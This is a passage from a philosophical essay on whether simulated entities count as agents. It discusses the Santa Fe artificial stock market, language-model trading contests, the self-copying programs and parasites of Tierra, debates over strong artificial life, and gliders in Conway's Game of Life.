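Here x is the number of shares the trader wants, F is its forecast of the next price plus dividend, p is the current price, and r is the interest rate on the bond. λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of its forecast. Suppose the price is 100, the dividend is 10, the interest rate is 5%, and λσ² is 2. The rule above forecasts 0.96 × 110 = 105.6. Since 100 in the bond would grow to 105, the trader wants (105.6 − 105) / 2 = 0.3 shares. If it used a rule with 0.98 in place of 0.96, it would forecast 107.8 and want 1.4 shares.

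Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two learning speeds, for 250,000 periods per run. When the traders revised their sets of rules about once every 1,000 periods, the price soon converged on the value that standard theory predicts for investors with identical and correct expectations. Little trading took place, and no bubbles or crashes appeared. When the traders revised their rules about once every 250 periods, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, and they exchanged about three times as many shares.

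To test what the traders used to make forecasts, the designers included two useless pieces of information in the description of the market, one always "on" and the other always "off". If the traders' rules came to include price trends more often than these two, the traders must have found trends helpful. With slow learning, the use of trends died away. With faster learning, it grew and then levelled off after about 150,000 periods. Beliefs about trends can support one another, because if enough traders expect a rising price to keep rising, they buy, and the price rises. Norman Ehrentreich re-examined the model in 2002 and suggested corrections, so the details of this result may be wrong. The way the traders revise their rules is part of the design and doesn't depend on this result.

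The Santa Fe traders easily meet the modest definition. They respond to prices, their orders change those prices, and each order serves the goal of holding the best mix of stock and bond. The designers supplied that goal and the formula for pursuing it, but they did not supply the forecasts a trader uses after 100,000 periods, which were selected based on its past successes and failures.

### Whether the agents in economic models have agency

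Some economists use the word "agent" so broadly that calling a simulated trader an agent doesn't settle whether it is a real one. Tesfatsion (2022), in *Agent-Based Computational Economics*, defines an agent as a software entity in a computed world that can affect what happens there. Agents in this sense can represent people, institutions or the weather. A simulated rainstorm that ruins a harvest would be an agent, and so would the simulated farmer who decides what to plant.

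The historian of economics Philip Mirowski went further and proposed making markets, not traders, the main subject of computational economics. In his theory, each type of market is an automaton, or "markomaton", that runs a set of algorithms. People are outside the automaton; they choose which types of market to use and sometimes bend the rules. LiCalzi and colleagues note that Mirowski drew on the random-trader research, which seemed to show that economists could study a market's rules without considering how its traders think.

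Davis (2013), in *The emergence of agent-based modeling in economics*, asks whether the agents in these models have real agency or are only placeholders for factors that economists want to count. He objects that Mirowski's theory leaves out how agents react and plan within an economy, and uses the Santa Fe traders as the counterexample. The traders rank their rules by past performance, which requires a kind of memory, and they do it to perform better in future, which gives them a kind of foresight. Tesfatsion (2006), in *Agents Come to Bits*, also replies to Mirowski, arguing that economists can model the whole economy as a system of interacting agents and need not restrict themselves to markets.

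Davis needs to explain why the agent is the trader rather than the market above it or the rules below it. A firm is an agent made up of other agents. Davis calls a trader a "basic" agent because it reorganizes its rules, but the rules don't reorganize themselves. Davis admits that the argument for stopping at this level may not convince everyone. But the distinction fits the Santa Fe market program well, because a forecasting rule can't test or replace anything.

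This is a stricter standard than the modest definition. Thermostats and random traders never reorganize their rules, so neither would have agency in Davis's sense. Oddly, a trader that learns may not remain the same individual, because Davis identifies a basic agent with its collection of rules and accepts that enough change to those rules may make it a different one. A fast-learning Santa Fe trader goes through about 1,000 rounds of rule replacement in 250,000 periods. By the end, it may have none of its original rules, and only its place in the program would connect it to the trader that began the run.

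### The same program on a live exchange

Simulated traders, whether random or learning, don't exchange anything outside the computer, but trading programs on real exchanges do. Suppose a program sells 100 shares whenever the best bid is at least 50 and it still has shares left. An engineer could run it in four settings.

| Setting | Source of the prices | Can its orders move the price? | What a sale changes outside the computer |
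|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past prices | Records of an old market | No | Nothing |
| Simulated market | Orders from simulated traders | Yes | Nothing |
| Live prices with a pretend account | A real exchange | No | Nothing |
| Live exchange with a real account | A real exchange | Yes, though often very little | Who owns the shares and the money |

If the best bid is 50.20, the program makes the same comparison and issues the same order in all four settings. The live exchange is the only setting where a buyer then owns 100 more shares and has to pay £5,020 for them.

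The settings also differ in whether the program's trades affect prices. In the replay, the program could sell a million shares and the next price would still be the one in the records, so a replay is a poor test of large orders. The replay still has a feedback loop, because each sale reduces the stored number of shares that the program checks before it sells again. A pretend account uses live prices, but its trades don't affect them, so it is also a poor test of large orders. In the simulated market, the prices are invented but respond to the program's trades.

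Some systems could combine simulated and live trading. Von Csefalvay imagines a financial firm in which simulated traders explore how various market conditions might interact, live traders act on what they find, and the results of the real trades correct the simulation. The simulated traders' choices would then affect real prices, even though they don't trade real shares themselves.

### Language models as traders

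In 2025 and 2026, several groups let large language models make the trading decisions. A replay is an especially bad test for such a model because its training data may include the prices it is supposed to predict, a problem ThinkAdvisor (2026) discusses as lookahead bias. The model would then have the kind of unsensed facts that Russell and Norvig warned against, so researchers have turned to live markets.

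*LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 language models on US stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. At each step, a model receives current market conditions, other relevant signals and its own earlier decisions, then decides how to divide its portfolio. Such a test doesn't require real money. If a model puts 60% into a stock that rises by 2% and keeps the rest in cash, a program can calculate a gain of 1.2% without buying anything.

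In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 held in 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks, all under the same prompts. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* asked whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, four of the six lost money, and ChatGPT lost the most, 63%. That loss of about $6,300 was real, but it fell on the owner of the account, not on the model, which had nothing to lose.

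The headline of the Protos article is stronger than the contest's results justify. If each model had an independent, even chance of making a profit, at least two of the six would do so 89% of the time. Two winners are therefore no evidence of skill, and four losers in a single fortnight are weak evidence that language models can't trade.

In a longer 2026 study at the University of Hong Kong, *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues had agents powered by ten models trade currencies in a live market under identical conditions for six weeks. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports results from a 9.9% gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. Models that traded more often or took greater risks didn't necessarily earn more, and the ranking only partly matched the school's earlier tests of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also found that the models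 had distinct trading styles. These styles are better evidence about how the models choose than six weeks of profits, which may depend heavily on luck.

Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet", ThinkAdvisor reported in May 2026. The company was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before trading. A model that reads prices, places orders and then has to deal with the positions it has taken meets the modest definition of an agent, whether or not it makes money.

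### Being an agent and resembling a person

People who build simulated markets may claim that a simulated trader is an agent, or that it is an accurate model of a human trader. Neither claim implies the other. Gode and Sunder said they didn't intend their random traders to describe how individuals behave. Conversely, a formula that uses people's age and income to predict how many shares they will sell might be very accurate, but it isn't an agent, because it doesn't sense or sell anything.

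The second claim is much harder to establish. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, criticize research that uses simulated humans to learn about real ones. One of them is Stan Franklin, and they adopt the definition of an autonomous agent that he and Graesser had proposed. They accept that software can be an agent by that definition. But before drawing conclusions about people from a simulated human, they say, researchers must show that the two are sufficiently alike in five respects:

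- The mechanism that selects the next action.
- Their surroundings and bodily experience.
- Their history of learning and evolution.
- Their social and cultural setting.
- The institutions around them, with their norms, practices and technologies.

Kugele and colleagues believe that nobody can do this at present. They use a pocket watch to explain why similar behaviour isn't enough. After watching its hands for a few hours, a programmer could write a few lines of code that draw a watch with hands turning at the same rates. The drawing would look right, but it wouldn't stop after a few days without winding, and nobody could use it to find out what would happen if a watchmaker tightened the hairspring.

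The random traders resemble this imitation watch. Duffy reports that a legal maximum price lowers the prices people agree on in experiments, even when it is above the equilibrium price and should make no difference. Random traders produce the same effect, but only because the maximum cuts off the top of the range from which they draw, while people may have other reasons. Human bidders also sometimes offer more than a unit is worth to them, which a constrained random trader can never do. In another experiment, people who proposed a price often got a worse deal than those who accepted one. Inexperienced people made this mistake about as often as random traders did, but experienced people learned to avoid it.

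A model can be useful without this kind of accuracy. In *Agent-Based Modeling's Open Methodology Approach*, Davis discusses the idea that an economic simulation may imitate a merely possible system, and so explain how something could come about. The Santa Fe market can show that traders who learn quickly could produce bubbles without any news. To show that real bubbles arise this way, economists would need evidence about real traders.

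Gallagher and Mastrogiorgio doubt that more detail would always help, arguing that some economic interactions depend on people's bodies and institutions in ways that no program can specify in advance. They start from Hofstadter's question of whether an artificial ant colony is possible, given that ants' interactions depend on their size and six legs as much as on the information in their brains. The objection is stronger for a crowded trading floor or a negotiation over dinner than for an electronic auction, where traders interact only through bids and asks, which a computer can reproduce exactly. Whether simulated traders can stand in for people is also a separate question from whether they are agents, and the objection addresses only the first.

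## Self-copying programs in Tierra

The Santa Fe traders replaced their own forecasting rules, but economists had chosen the goal those rules served. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built a simulated world, Tierra, and put into it a program that only copied itself. Copying errors accumulated, and some of the program's descendants became parasites of others. Ray believed he was creating life, not just modelling it. If he was right, a simulation can contain real organisms, and perhaps agents whose goals no designer gave them.

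### How the programs copy themselves

Tierra, named after the Spanish word for Earth, is a virtual computer, meaning one that software imitates on an ordinary machine. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, compares its processor time to the energy that organisms get from the sun, and its memory to the space they live in. The memory, which he calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. He began each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which works as follows:

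1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its size.
2. It asks for a free block of memory of that size.
3. It copies its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It divides. The copy receives a virtual processor of its own, and the parent can no longer write to it.

The parent then returns to the second step and continues indefinitely. The first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813.

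An operating system allocates processor time and memory. A "slicer" gives each program a little processor time in turn. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read or run the code there. After about 400,000 instructions, or two minutes on Ray's laptop, the programs occupy 80% of the soup, and a "reaper" begins to remove them. New programs join the bottom of the reaper's queue and move up when they make errors. The reaper always removes the program at the top. That program loses its processor and its exclusive write access to its memory, but its code stays in the soup.

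Mutations come from two main sources. The system flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and it miscopies about one in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. At that copying error rate, roughly one in every 12 to 31 new copies of the ancestor contains an error. Almost any such error would break a program in an ordinary machine language, so Ray designed a more tolerant one with only 32 instructions. A jump instruction in this language specifies its destination with a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of a numerical address, and the processor goes to the nearest place with the complementary pattern.

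### How parasites evolved

The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying code, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation changes the third digit of 1100, the start of the copying code is marked as the end of the program. The program then calculates its size as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45, so its offspring has no copying code.

This offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it searches for the missing copying code, it can find and run that of an ancestor within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions. This parasitism does not directly harm the host, although it creates a competitor. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

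Ray found several further stages:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | By running a nearby host's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code; the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | By using hosts, including the resistant one |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code, and by taking over the processor of any parasite that runs it |
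| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Only when it lies next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | By sitting between two social programs and capturing the processor that passes between them |

Ray wrote only the first of these. In another run, programs evolved with a marker in the middle instead of at the end, so they measured half their length and doubled it. Parasites also helped preserve variety. When Ray put 20 sizes of host together without mutation, eight were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite.

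By the modest definition, most of these programs are poor agents. They sense the soup by searching it, and the copies they write change what later searches find. But the ancestor measures itself once and then keeps copying regardless of what happens around it. If a jump finds no matching pattern, the processor ignores it and runs the next instruction. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* looks for another route when a door won't open, but the ancestor does nothing similar. A thermostat, which nobody thinks is alive, adjusts its behavior better than the ancestor does. So showing that Tierra's programs are alive would not be enough to show that they are agents.

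### The claim that the programs are alive

Ray wrote that his aim was "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning it can keep producing structures nobody designed. Computer viruses fail this test because they copy themselves but don't evolve. Most simulations of evolution fail it because the simulator selects the fittest data structures and copies them. In Tierra, the programs copy themselves, and those that succeed survive. After seeing the results, Ray concluded that "it is rather easy to create life".

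Christopher Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, predicted in 1989 that artificial life would be "genuine life" made of different stuff (quoted in Rocha's 2026 lecture notes, *the logical mechanisms of life*). His example was a program of simulated birds called boids. He agreed that boids are nothing like birds, but held that a flock of boids and a flock of birds are both real cases of flocking. His position, known as strong artificial life, holds that the properties necessary and sufficient for life are purely formal, so a computer can realize a living system, not only simulate one (Thompson 2012). On this view, being alive is what Chalmers calls an organizational invariant.

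Tierra's programs may not meet even Ray's own definition of life. Rennard's *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2004) reports that researchers who measured evolution in Tierra and similar systems found that adaptive success grows for a while and then stagnates, whereas in nature it seems to keep growing. The usual explanations are that the soup is small and uniform, and that its "chemistry" is simple and fixed. Rennard also says that Claus Emmeche compared the programs with a list of eight features of life and found that they fell short on three. Their reproduction uses up no matter, they are not very stable, and it is doubtful whether redistributing a computer's electrical energy counts as metabolism.

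The biologist Howard Pattee, as quoted by Rocha, distinguished simulations, which are models that "symbolically 'stand for' something else", from realizations, which are "literal, material models that implement functions". Making a simulation more accurate does not turn it into a realization, and a realization need not be accurate. A crude mechanical pump can keep a patient alive even though it barely resembles a heart.

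The distinction applies differently to different functions of Tierra's programs. The copying is literal, because after a program divides there are two sets of instructions where there was one, and neither represents an organism somewhere else. Tierra's records are like bids on an auction site, which are themselves bids. The programs feed only by analogy, since running doesn't give a program energy, and the computer draws its power from the wall whichever program is running. So Tierra contains real replication and, while it lasts, real evolution by natural selection. Whether it contains life depends on whether life requires more than replication and evolution.

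Pattee proposed that artificial organisms inside a computer might be realizations of life if they came to perform measurements, meaning that they sorted their environment into categories. Ray similarly describes the programs' searches as measurements of the soup. He argues that the marker in the middle of some later programs acquired a new meaning, because the programs used its address to calculate half their length. However, the ability to search was part of the language Ray designed, and only the use of it evolved. Rocha notes that some critics deny that new kinds of measurement can emerge in a computational environment at all.

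Rocha worries more generally that people who build artificial organisms will tend to make them fit their own theory of life. Biologists can study bacteria without first agreeing on a definition of life, but someone who builds an artificial organism needs a theory to say whether it is alive. Ray defined life as replication plus evolution and then wrote a program that replicates and evolves. The parasites surprised him, but that doesn't show his definition was right.

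### Rasmussen's two realities

In 1992 the physicist Steen Rasmussen made a more ambitious argument, which Rennard sets out in six steps. The first three are that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, that life is a physical process, and that we have criteria for telling living things from nonliving ones. Rasmussen concluded from these that life in a computer is possible. He then argued that an artificial organism must perceive a reality, R2, which is as real to it as our reality, R1, is to us. In his view, R1 and R2 have the same ontological status, so we can learn about realities in general by studying different versions of R2.

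Rasmussen's first inference needs the further premise that life, unlike rain, depends only on organization. Without it, the same reasoning would put rain inside the computer, because a rainstorm is also a physical process that we can tell apart from other things. The third step is also open to doubt, and Rasmussen acknowledges in a Danish article, *Aspekter af liv, information, virkelighed og fysik*, that there is no general agreement about what life is.

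The claim about the two realities seems true in the modest sense that the soup is the parasite's whole environment for the purposes of cause and effect. Whether a parasite reproduces depends on whether a host's code lies within range, and the weather outside the laboratory makes no difference. But Rasmussen says that the organism perceives its reality, and a search for the pattern 1100 is perception only in the weak sense that a thermostat perceives temperature. As with Hofstadter's simulated hurricane, the stronger version of the claim assumes that there is somebody inside to whom things seem real.

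John Sullins, whom Rennard quotes, finds the argument circular. Rasmussen treats the artificial reality (R2) as equal to ours (R1) because living agents interact with it, but R2 would already have to be equal to R1 before it could produce living agents. One might also object that R2 vanishes if somebody unplugs the computer, while nothing that happens in R2 could switch off R1. Rasmussen answered such doubts by asking why either reality should have priority, and Rennard points out that nobody has proved that ours is the fundamental one. These are fair replies to the objection about unplugging, since a thing can depend on something else and still be real, but they don't remove the circularity.

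### What would the organism be?

In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Eric Olson (1997) asks what someone is pointing at when they point at a pulsating image on a monitor and say "That is alive". He disputes the claim that one can create an organism just by programming a computer. If such organisms exist, there should be answers to plain questions about them, such as what they are made of, where they are, and what prevents one from biting him. He has no objection to using computers to study life, or to the idea that somebody might build an organism out of nuts, bolts and wires.

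The answer Olson had heard most often was that the programs are patterns of pure information. In this sense, a program is what its author copyrights, rather than any copy on a disk. Olson objects that such a pattern cannot change. If someone corrupts one copy, the program stays the same and still runs properly elsewhere. Living things grow, metabolize and die, so he compares calling a program alive to calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive, as opposed to the individual elephants "tromping around India".

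He has a second argument. An elephant also embodies complicated patterns of information, which are at least as lifelike as any program. If patterns can be alive, then there is a living informational elephant as well as the physical one, but nobody would conclude that the physical elephant isn't alive. By the same reasoning, if a program's pattern were alive, the physical thing inside the computer that embodies it should be alive too, so the first answer still requires a living thing in the hardware.

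Olson also argues against identifying the organism with a process in the hardware, a complicated electrical event. If any electronic process is lifelike enough to be an organism, he replies, so is an elephant's metabolism, which is also a process. There would then be two living elephants wherever we thought there was one: the animal and a process happening to it that has no ears or weight. And since an elephant's metabolism can't exist without an elephant, a living process in a computer would again require a living physical object.

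The organism might also live in a world of its own, nowhere inside the computer, with its own matter and laws of nature. The monitor would then show pictures of events in another universe. Olson attributes this view to Rasmussen and compares it with the idea that Tolkien, by writing *The Hobbit*, created a planet made of rock and inhabited by goblins. Almost nobody believes this about novels. If it were true, storytellers would be morally responsible for their characters' suffering. The idea also has technical problems, because no novel is detailed enough to pick out one particular world, and some novels contradict themselves.

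Programs are more detailed than novels. Ideally, an artificial-life program produces a definite result from any starting conditions, while Conan Doyle's 1,200 or so pages on Sherlock Holmes don't let us work out what Holmes would have done with a modern case. But Olson argues that adding detail to a description doesn't make it more likely to be true of something, and if anything makes it less likely, since there are more ways to be wrong. Someone who still thinks that programmers create worlds has to explain why novelists don't. If novelists do create worlds, then creating organisms is nothing special, and artificial life remains impressive only for its power to simulate.

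Olson finds it most defensible to say that the organism is a material object, part of the computer itself. A chemical metabolism binds lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and an electronic process of similar complexity might conceivably bind some of a computer's metal and silicon into a living thing. We could open the case and see it, a spidery object. It could move only by taking in more of the hardware or giving some up, so it would be more like a plant than an animal. When the program stopped, it would die and leave "a wiry corpse". Olson calls this hypothesis bold but "not obviously absurd". It would also avoid Harnad's (1993) objection, in *Artificial Life*, that virtual organisms are no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot.

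Tierra fits this description badly. Each program has about 80 bytes of memory to itself, but one real processor runs them all in turn, so hundreds of supposed organisms would share nearly all their working parts. It is hard to see what would make one program's 80 bytes a single living object separate from its neighbour's. A machine with separate circuits for each organism would be a better candidate.

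Rennard answers an earlier version of Olson's argument, which compared computer-generated organisms to computer-generated mountains. He says that designers control a simulation, while the properties of an artificial world emerge from its local rules and surprise the people who wrote them. But a weather model also works from local rules and often surprises meteorologists, and it produces no real rain. Olson's comparison with novels has a better reply, which is that a novel does nothing when nobody is reading it, whereas removing the hosts in Tierra really stops the parasites from multiplying. This is no reason to believe in another world, though, because all the causes and effects are in the computer.

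### Whether Olson's question undermines simulated agents

The same question applies to the simulated trader that sold a hundred shares. Its program, considered as copyrightable text, has never sold or refused anything. If the trader lived in another world, Olson's comparison with novels would apply to it too. The only remaining candidate is the hardware.

This is much less strange for an agent than for an organism. Olson's spidery object is hard to believe in because programming would have to turn lifeless metal into something alive. By contrast, programming a piece of metal to select between two outputs is familiar from electronic thermostats. We can say that the computer, or the part of it that runs the trader's program and stores its data, compares the price with the limit and issues the order. The process is something the computer does, so we don't need to treat it as a second agent.

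When one processor runs 25 traders in turn, it is hard to say how many agents there are, because the hardware doesn't divide neatly into 25 physical objects. Each trader has its own memory and goal, but they share the circuits that do the comparing. Two firms that share an office and a bookkeeper are still two firms, because each has its own accounts and aims, and we can count traders the same way. If an agent must be a distinct physical object, then there is only one agent, the computer, which pursues 25 goals on behalf of 25 fictional characters, but something real still makes the selections.

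Olson's argument does rule out saying that a simulated trader lives in its market as a fish lives in the sea. The trader is a physical process in a computer, and it is "in" the simulated market only in Chalmers's sense of interacting with it.

### The demand for something at stake

Some biologists and philosophers would reject all these agents for a different reason, because nothing depends on what the agents do. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must define its own individuality, so that its own activity creates the boundary between it and its surroundings. It must be the active source of what it does. And it must regulate its behaviour by norms that come from its own need to continue existing.

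A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it drives its own movement, and sugar is good for it because it will fall apart without food. A thermostat fails the first and third conditions. A manufacturer made its casing, someone else chose its target of 20 degrees, and a freezing room doesn't harm it.

Jaeger and Riedl (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm could do what the bacterium does. In their view, an organism lives in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and useful clues are scarce and ambiguous. It must work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem, and things are relevant to it because it has to hold itself together against decay. An algorithm lives in a "small world", where somebody has defined every possible input and operation in advance. It can solve only the problems its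 rules contain, "explicitly or implicitly", and so can only mimic agency.

Tierra is a good test of this claim because its whole world consists of 32 instructions and a block of memory. Its evolution stagnates, which counts in favour of Jaeger and Riedl. The parasites seem to count against them, since Ray did not define parasitism in advance. They could answer that he defined it implicitly, through the rule that lets programs run one another's code. But if "implicitly" covers everything that can follow from the rules, it is unclear what an algorithm could do to refute them. The laws of physics also limit what a bacterium can do, so Jaeger and Riedl have to show that physical laws don't contain life's possibilities in the way that Tierra's rules contain parasites. They believe the difference is that organisms make themselves in a way no formal system can fully capture.

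In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) question whether self-maintenance would be enough for agency. They accept that chemical droplets and robots can pursue goals, but they require an agent to really decide, at least to some extent, what it will do next. In 1936 Alan Turing had distinguished automatic machines, whose every step follows from the one before, from choice machines, which stop and wait for an outside operator to choose. A cell that maintains itself through reliable mechanisms is, they argue, an organic automatic machine, because its next state follows from its present state and its surroundings, leaving nothing for the cell to decide. Putting a decision-maker inside the cell would not help, because the same question would arise about the decision-maker.

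They conjecture that living things may exploit a physical process that no algorithm can describe. Part of their evidence comes from robot controllers that researchers evolved directly on a chip of configurable transistors. These circuits worked much less well when moved to another part of the same chip, and algorithms based on a detailed analysis of them failed to reproduce their behaviour. These results show that the circuits depended on fine physical details, but a process can be very hard to model without being impossible to compute.

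The argument also has a consequence that most defenders of biological agency would not want. If reliable mechanisms exclude decisions, then neither bacteria nor people decide anything unless the conjecture is true. Many philosophers would reply that a decision can be part of an unbroken chain of causes. The soldier outside the office goes to the window because his program compared two routes, and he would have gone through the door if it had been open. An unpredictable event in the program might have changed the result, but it is hard to see how it would have made the choice more his own.

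### Can a program that can be deleted meet the demand?

Being deletable doesn't give a program interests, since a statue can be smashed and has none. The biological requirement is that the system's own activity keep it in existence. A thermostat program doesn't meet this requirement, because it stays in memory whether or not it ever switches on the heater. The soldier who runs from a grenade comes a little closer, because running preserves his hit points, but the code that controls him would survive the explosion.

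Tierra's programs come closer, because how long one lasts depends partly on how well it works. Errors move a program towards the reaper, and carrying out certain difficult instructions moves it away again. Yet the program does nothing to maintain itself. Unlike a bacterium, which decays when it stops working, a program that stopped running would stay intact until something interfered with it. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper "the creatures would live forever". Random bit flips would eventually destroy them, as his paper says, but at the usual rate they would damage an 80-instruction program only about once in every 7.5 million instructions the whole system executes. Early in a run, the reaper generally removes a program after it has reproduced once. Copying doesn't repair the parent or postpone its removal, but it does preserve the lineage, which would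 soon die out if its members stopped reproducing.

The best reply on behalf of programs is that someone could write one that does have to maintain itself. Suppose every part of a simulated organism, including the parts that store its controller, has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. The organism has to find simulated materials to replace what it loses. If it searches badly, its controller degrades and it searches worse, and soon nothing is left of it. Its boundary, its activity and its standard of success would then all depend on whether it keeps working. Barandiaran and colleagues describe agency as a form of organization and do not restrict it to living things, so they can't reject this program merely because it isn't made of proteins.

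Rennard describes a self-copying cell that Daniel Mange and colleagues designed in 2003. Its components produce one another and the cell's boundary. Mange and colleagues found that it passed Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's six-point checklist for autopoiesis, their term for a system's ability to continually produce itself, but didn't claim that it was alive. Maturana and Varela required a living system to produce itself in physical space, which a simulated organism doesn't do.

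While the decay rule is in force and nobody intervenes, the simulated organism lasts only as long as it keeps repairing itself. A critic could object that a programmer wrote that rule and could delete it, letting the organism last indefinitely, whereas nobody can change the chemistry that breaks down a bacterium. The operator could also restore the organism from a saved copy, as Ray did when he started new soups with programs he had stored on disk. These differences are real, but they concern what somebody outside could do. A simulated flood leaves no water in the machine room, but when this organism fails, the stored pattern that was making the selections is actually gone.

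The reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that having a stake in something requires feeling that it matters. *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (Chu and Ho, 2007) states that there was at that time no convincing example of a living system in a computer, and no hard argument that life could not be modelled as a computation.

Even if we accept the demand in full, it only separates systems that keep themselves going from systems that other people keep going. It doesn't separate real agents from simulated ones. A real thermostat fails it just as the simulated thermostat does, and so does a program that trades real shares. A simulated organism of the kind just described might meet it, as the bacterium does.

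## A moving pattern in a cellular automaton

In Tierra, each program had its own virtual processor and its own block of memory, which clearly separated it from the rest of the shared memory. Most simulations have a similar division, such as one piece of code for a trader and another for the market. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, so its code doesn't separate individuals from their environment. Anything that looks like an individual is a pattern that somebody has picked out. If such a pattern can be an agent, something other than a programmer's label has to separate it from its environment.

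### Five live cells crossing a grid

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, all the cells change at once:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Any other dead cell stays dead.

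A glider is a pattern of five live cells that repeats every four steps.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| Row 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| Row 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| Row 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

At step 0 the cell at the top has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell at the left of the second row has three, so it becomes live. Two cells die and two become live at every step, and after four steps the original shape is back, one cell down and one cell to the right. The pattern moves while the cells stay in place, just as a wave can cross a stadium while the spectators stay at their seats.

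Gliders don't need a designer. Randall Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, calculates how often they occur by chance. If each cell is live with probability p, the expected number of gliders per cell is

16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷

because a glider has 16 possible configurations, each with five live cells and 17 dead cells around them. The number is highest when p is 5/22, or about 0.23. A random grid of 100 by 100 cells then contains about one glider. Nearby live cells destroy almost all of these first gliders at once, but the rules soon produce others, and over a wide range of starting densities their number peaks after about 60 steps.

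### Beer's analysis of the glider

A glider keeps its shape only if the 17 dead cells are dead. An extra live cell among them would change the neighbour counts, and the next shape in the cycle might not form. Beer, a cognitive scientist, therefore counts them as part of the glider and treats them as a kind of boundary. He first proposed in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) that a glider could serve as a simple model of autopoiesis, the continual self-production that Maturana and Varela required of living things. The glider's cells affect one another's states through the rules, and this keeps regenerating the arrangement that makes them a glider.

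In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer worked out everything that a glider's immediate surroundings can do to it. The glider's 22 cells are surrounded by 24 others, which can be live or dead in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations. He tried each combination on both of the glider's basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later. The wedge survives 72,440 combinations and the rocket 22,496. Both shapes survive 1,148 of these, so at least one survives 93,788, or about 0.6% of the total.

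Beer sorts these combinations into six classes by what the glider becomes next. Two classes leave it on its normal course, one changes its configuration but not its direction, and the other three change its direction. Two combinations in the same class leave a given glider in the same state, so it will react in the same way to whatever it meets next. But what it meets can still differ, because the surrounding cells also keep changing. In three of Beer's examples, the first combination belonged to the same class, but one glider lasted a single step, another lasted three, and the third survived indefinitely. The classes follow from what has to be true of the neighbouring cells for a glider to persist, and don't correspond to anything like "food" or "predator".

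Surviving one step doesn't mean a glider will survive the next. When Beer placed each of the wedge's 72,440 survivable combinations on an otherwise empty grid and ran the rules, the glider lasted a second step in only 4,458 cases and more than ten steps in 2,241. Two gliders alone on a grid can overlap and carry on unaffected, or one or both can break up, but neither can change the other's course, because that requires live cells in at least two separate places around the glider.

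Following Maturana and Varela, Beer calls the interactions that a glider can survive its "cognitive domain", though he concedes that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. He goes further by calling destructive surroundings "bad" for the glider and the others "good", which he says brings "a subjective or phenomenal aspect" into the model. But he does not say that gliders are alive. In his 2020 paper, he describes the glider as a toy model and notes that Maturana and Varela reserved the word "living" for autopoietic systems in the physical world. He also reports that later work showed that gliders satisfy "an interpretation" of the conditions for autopoiesis.

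Talk of good and bad seems too strong, because anything that lasts for a while can survive some events and not others. A stone survives rain but not a sledgehammer. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo had made a related objection to theories of this kind. He argued that a system that only produces itself either survives or disintegrates, and that nothing can be better or worse for it unless it also regulates itself to stay away from the limits of what it can survive. Beer answers that a glider's surviving states differ in what they can withstand next, which implicitly gives them different values. The wedge is sturdier than the rocket, but a glider in empty space alternates between the two shapes at every step and does nothing to stay in the safer one.

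It is doubtful whether the glider is an agent under the modest definition. It has the required loop, because its next state depends on the cells around it and its own cells affect what those become. But like the Goomba, it has no obvious goal. If something turns it, it continues in the new direction and never corrects its course.

### Taylor's evolved organisms

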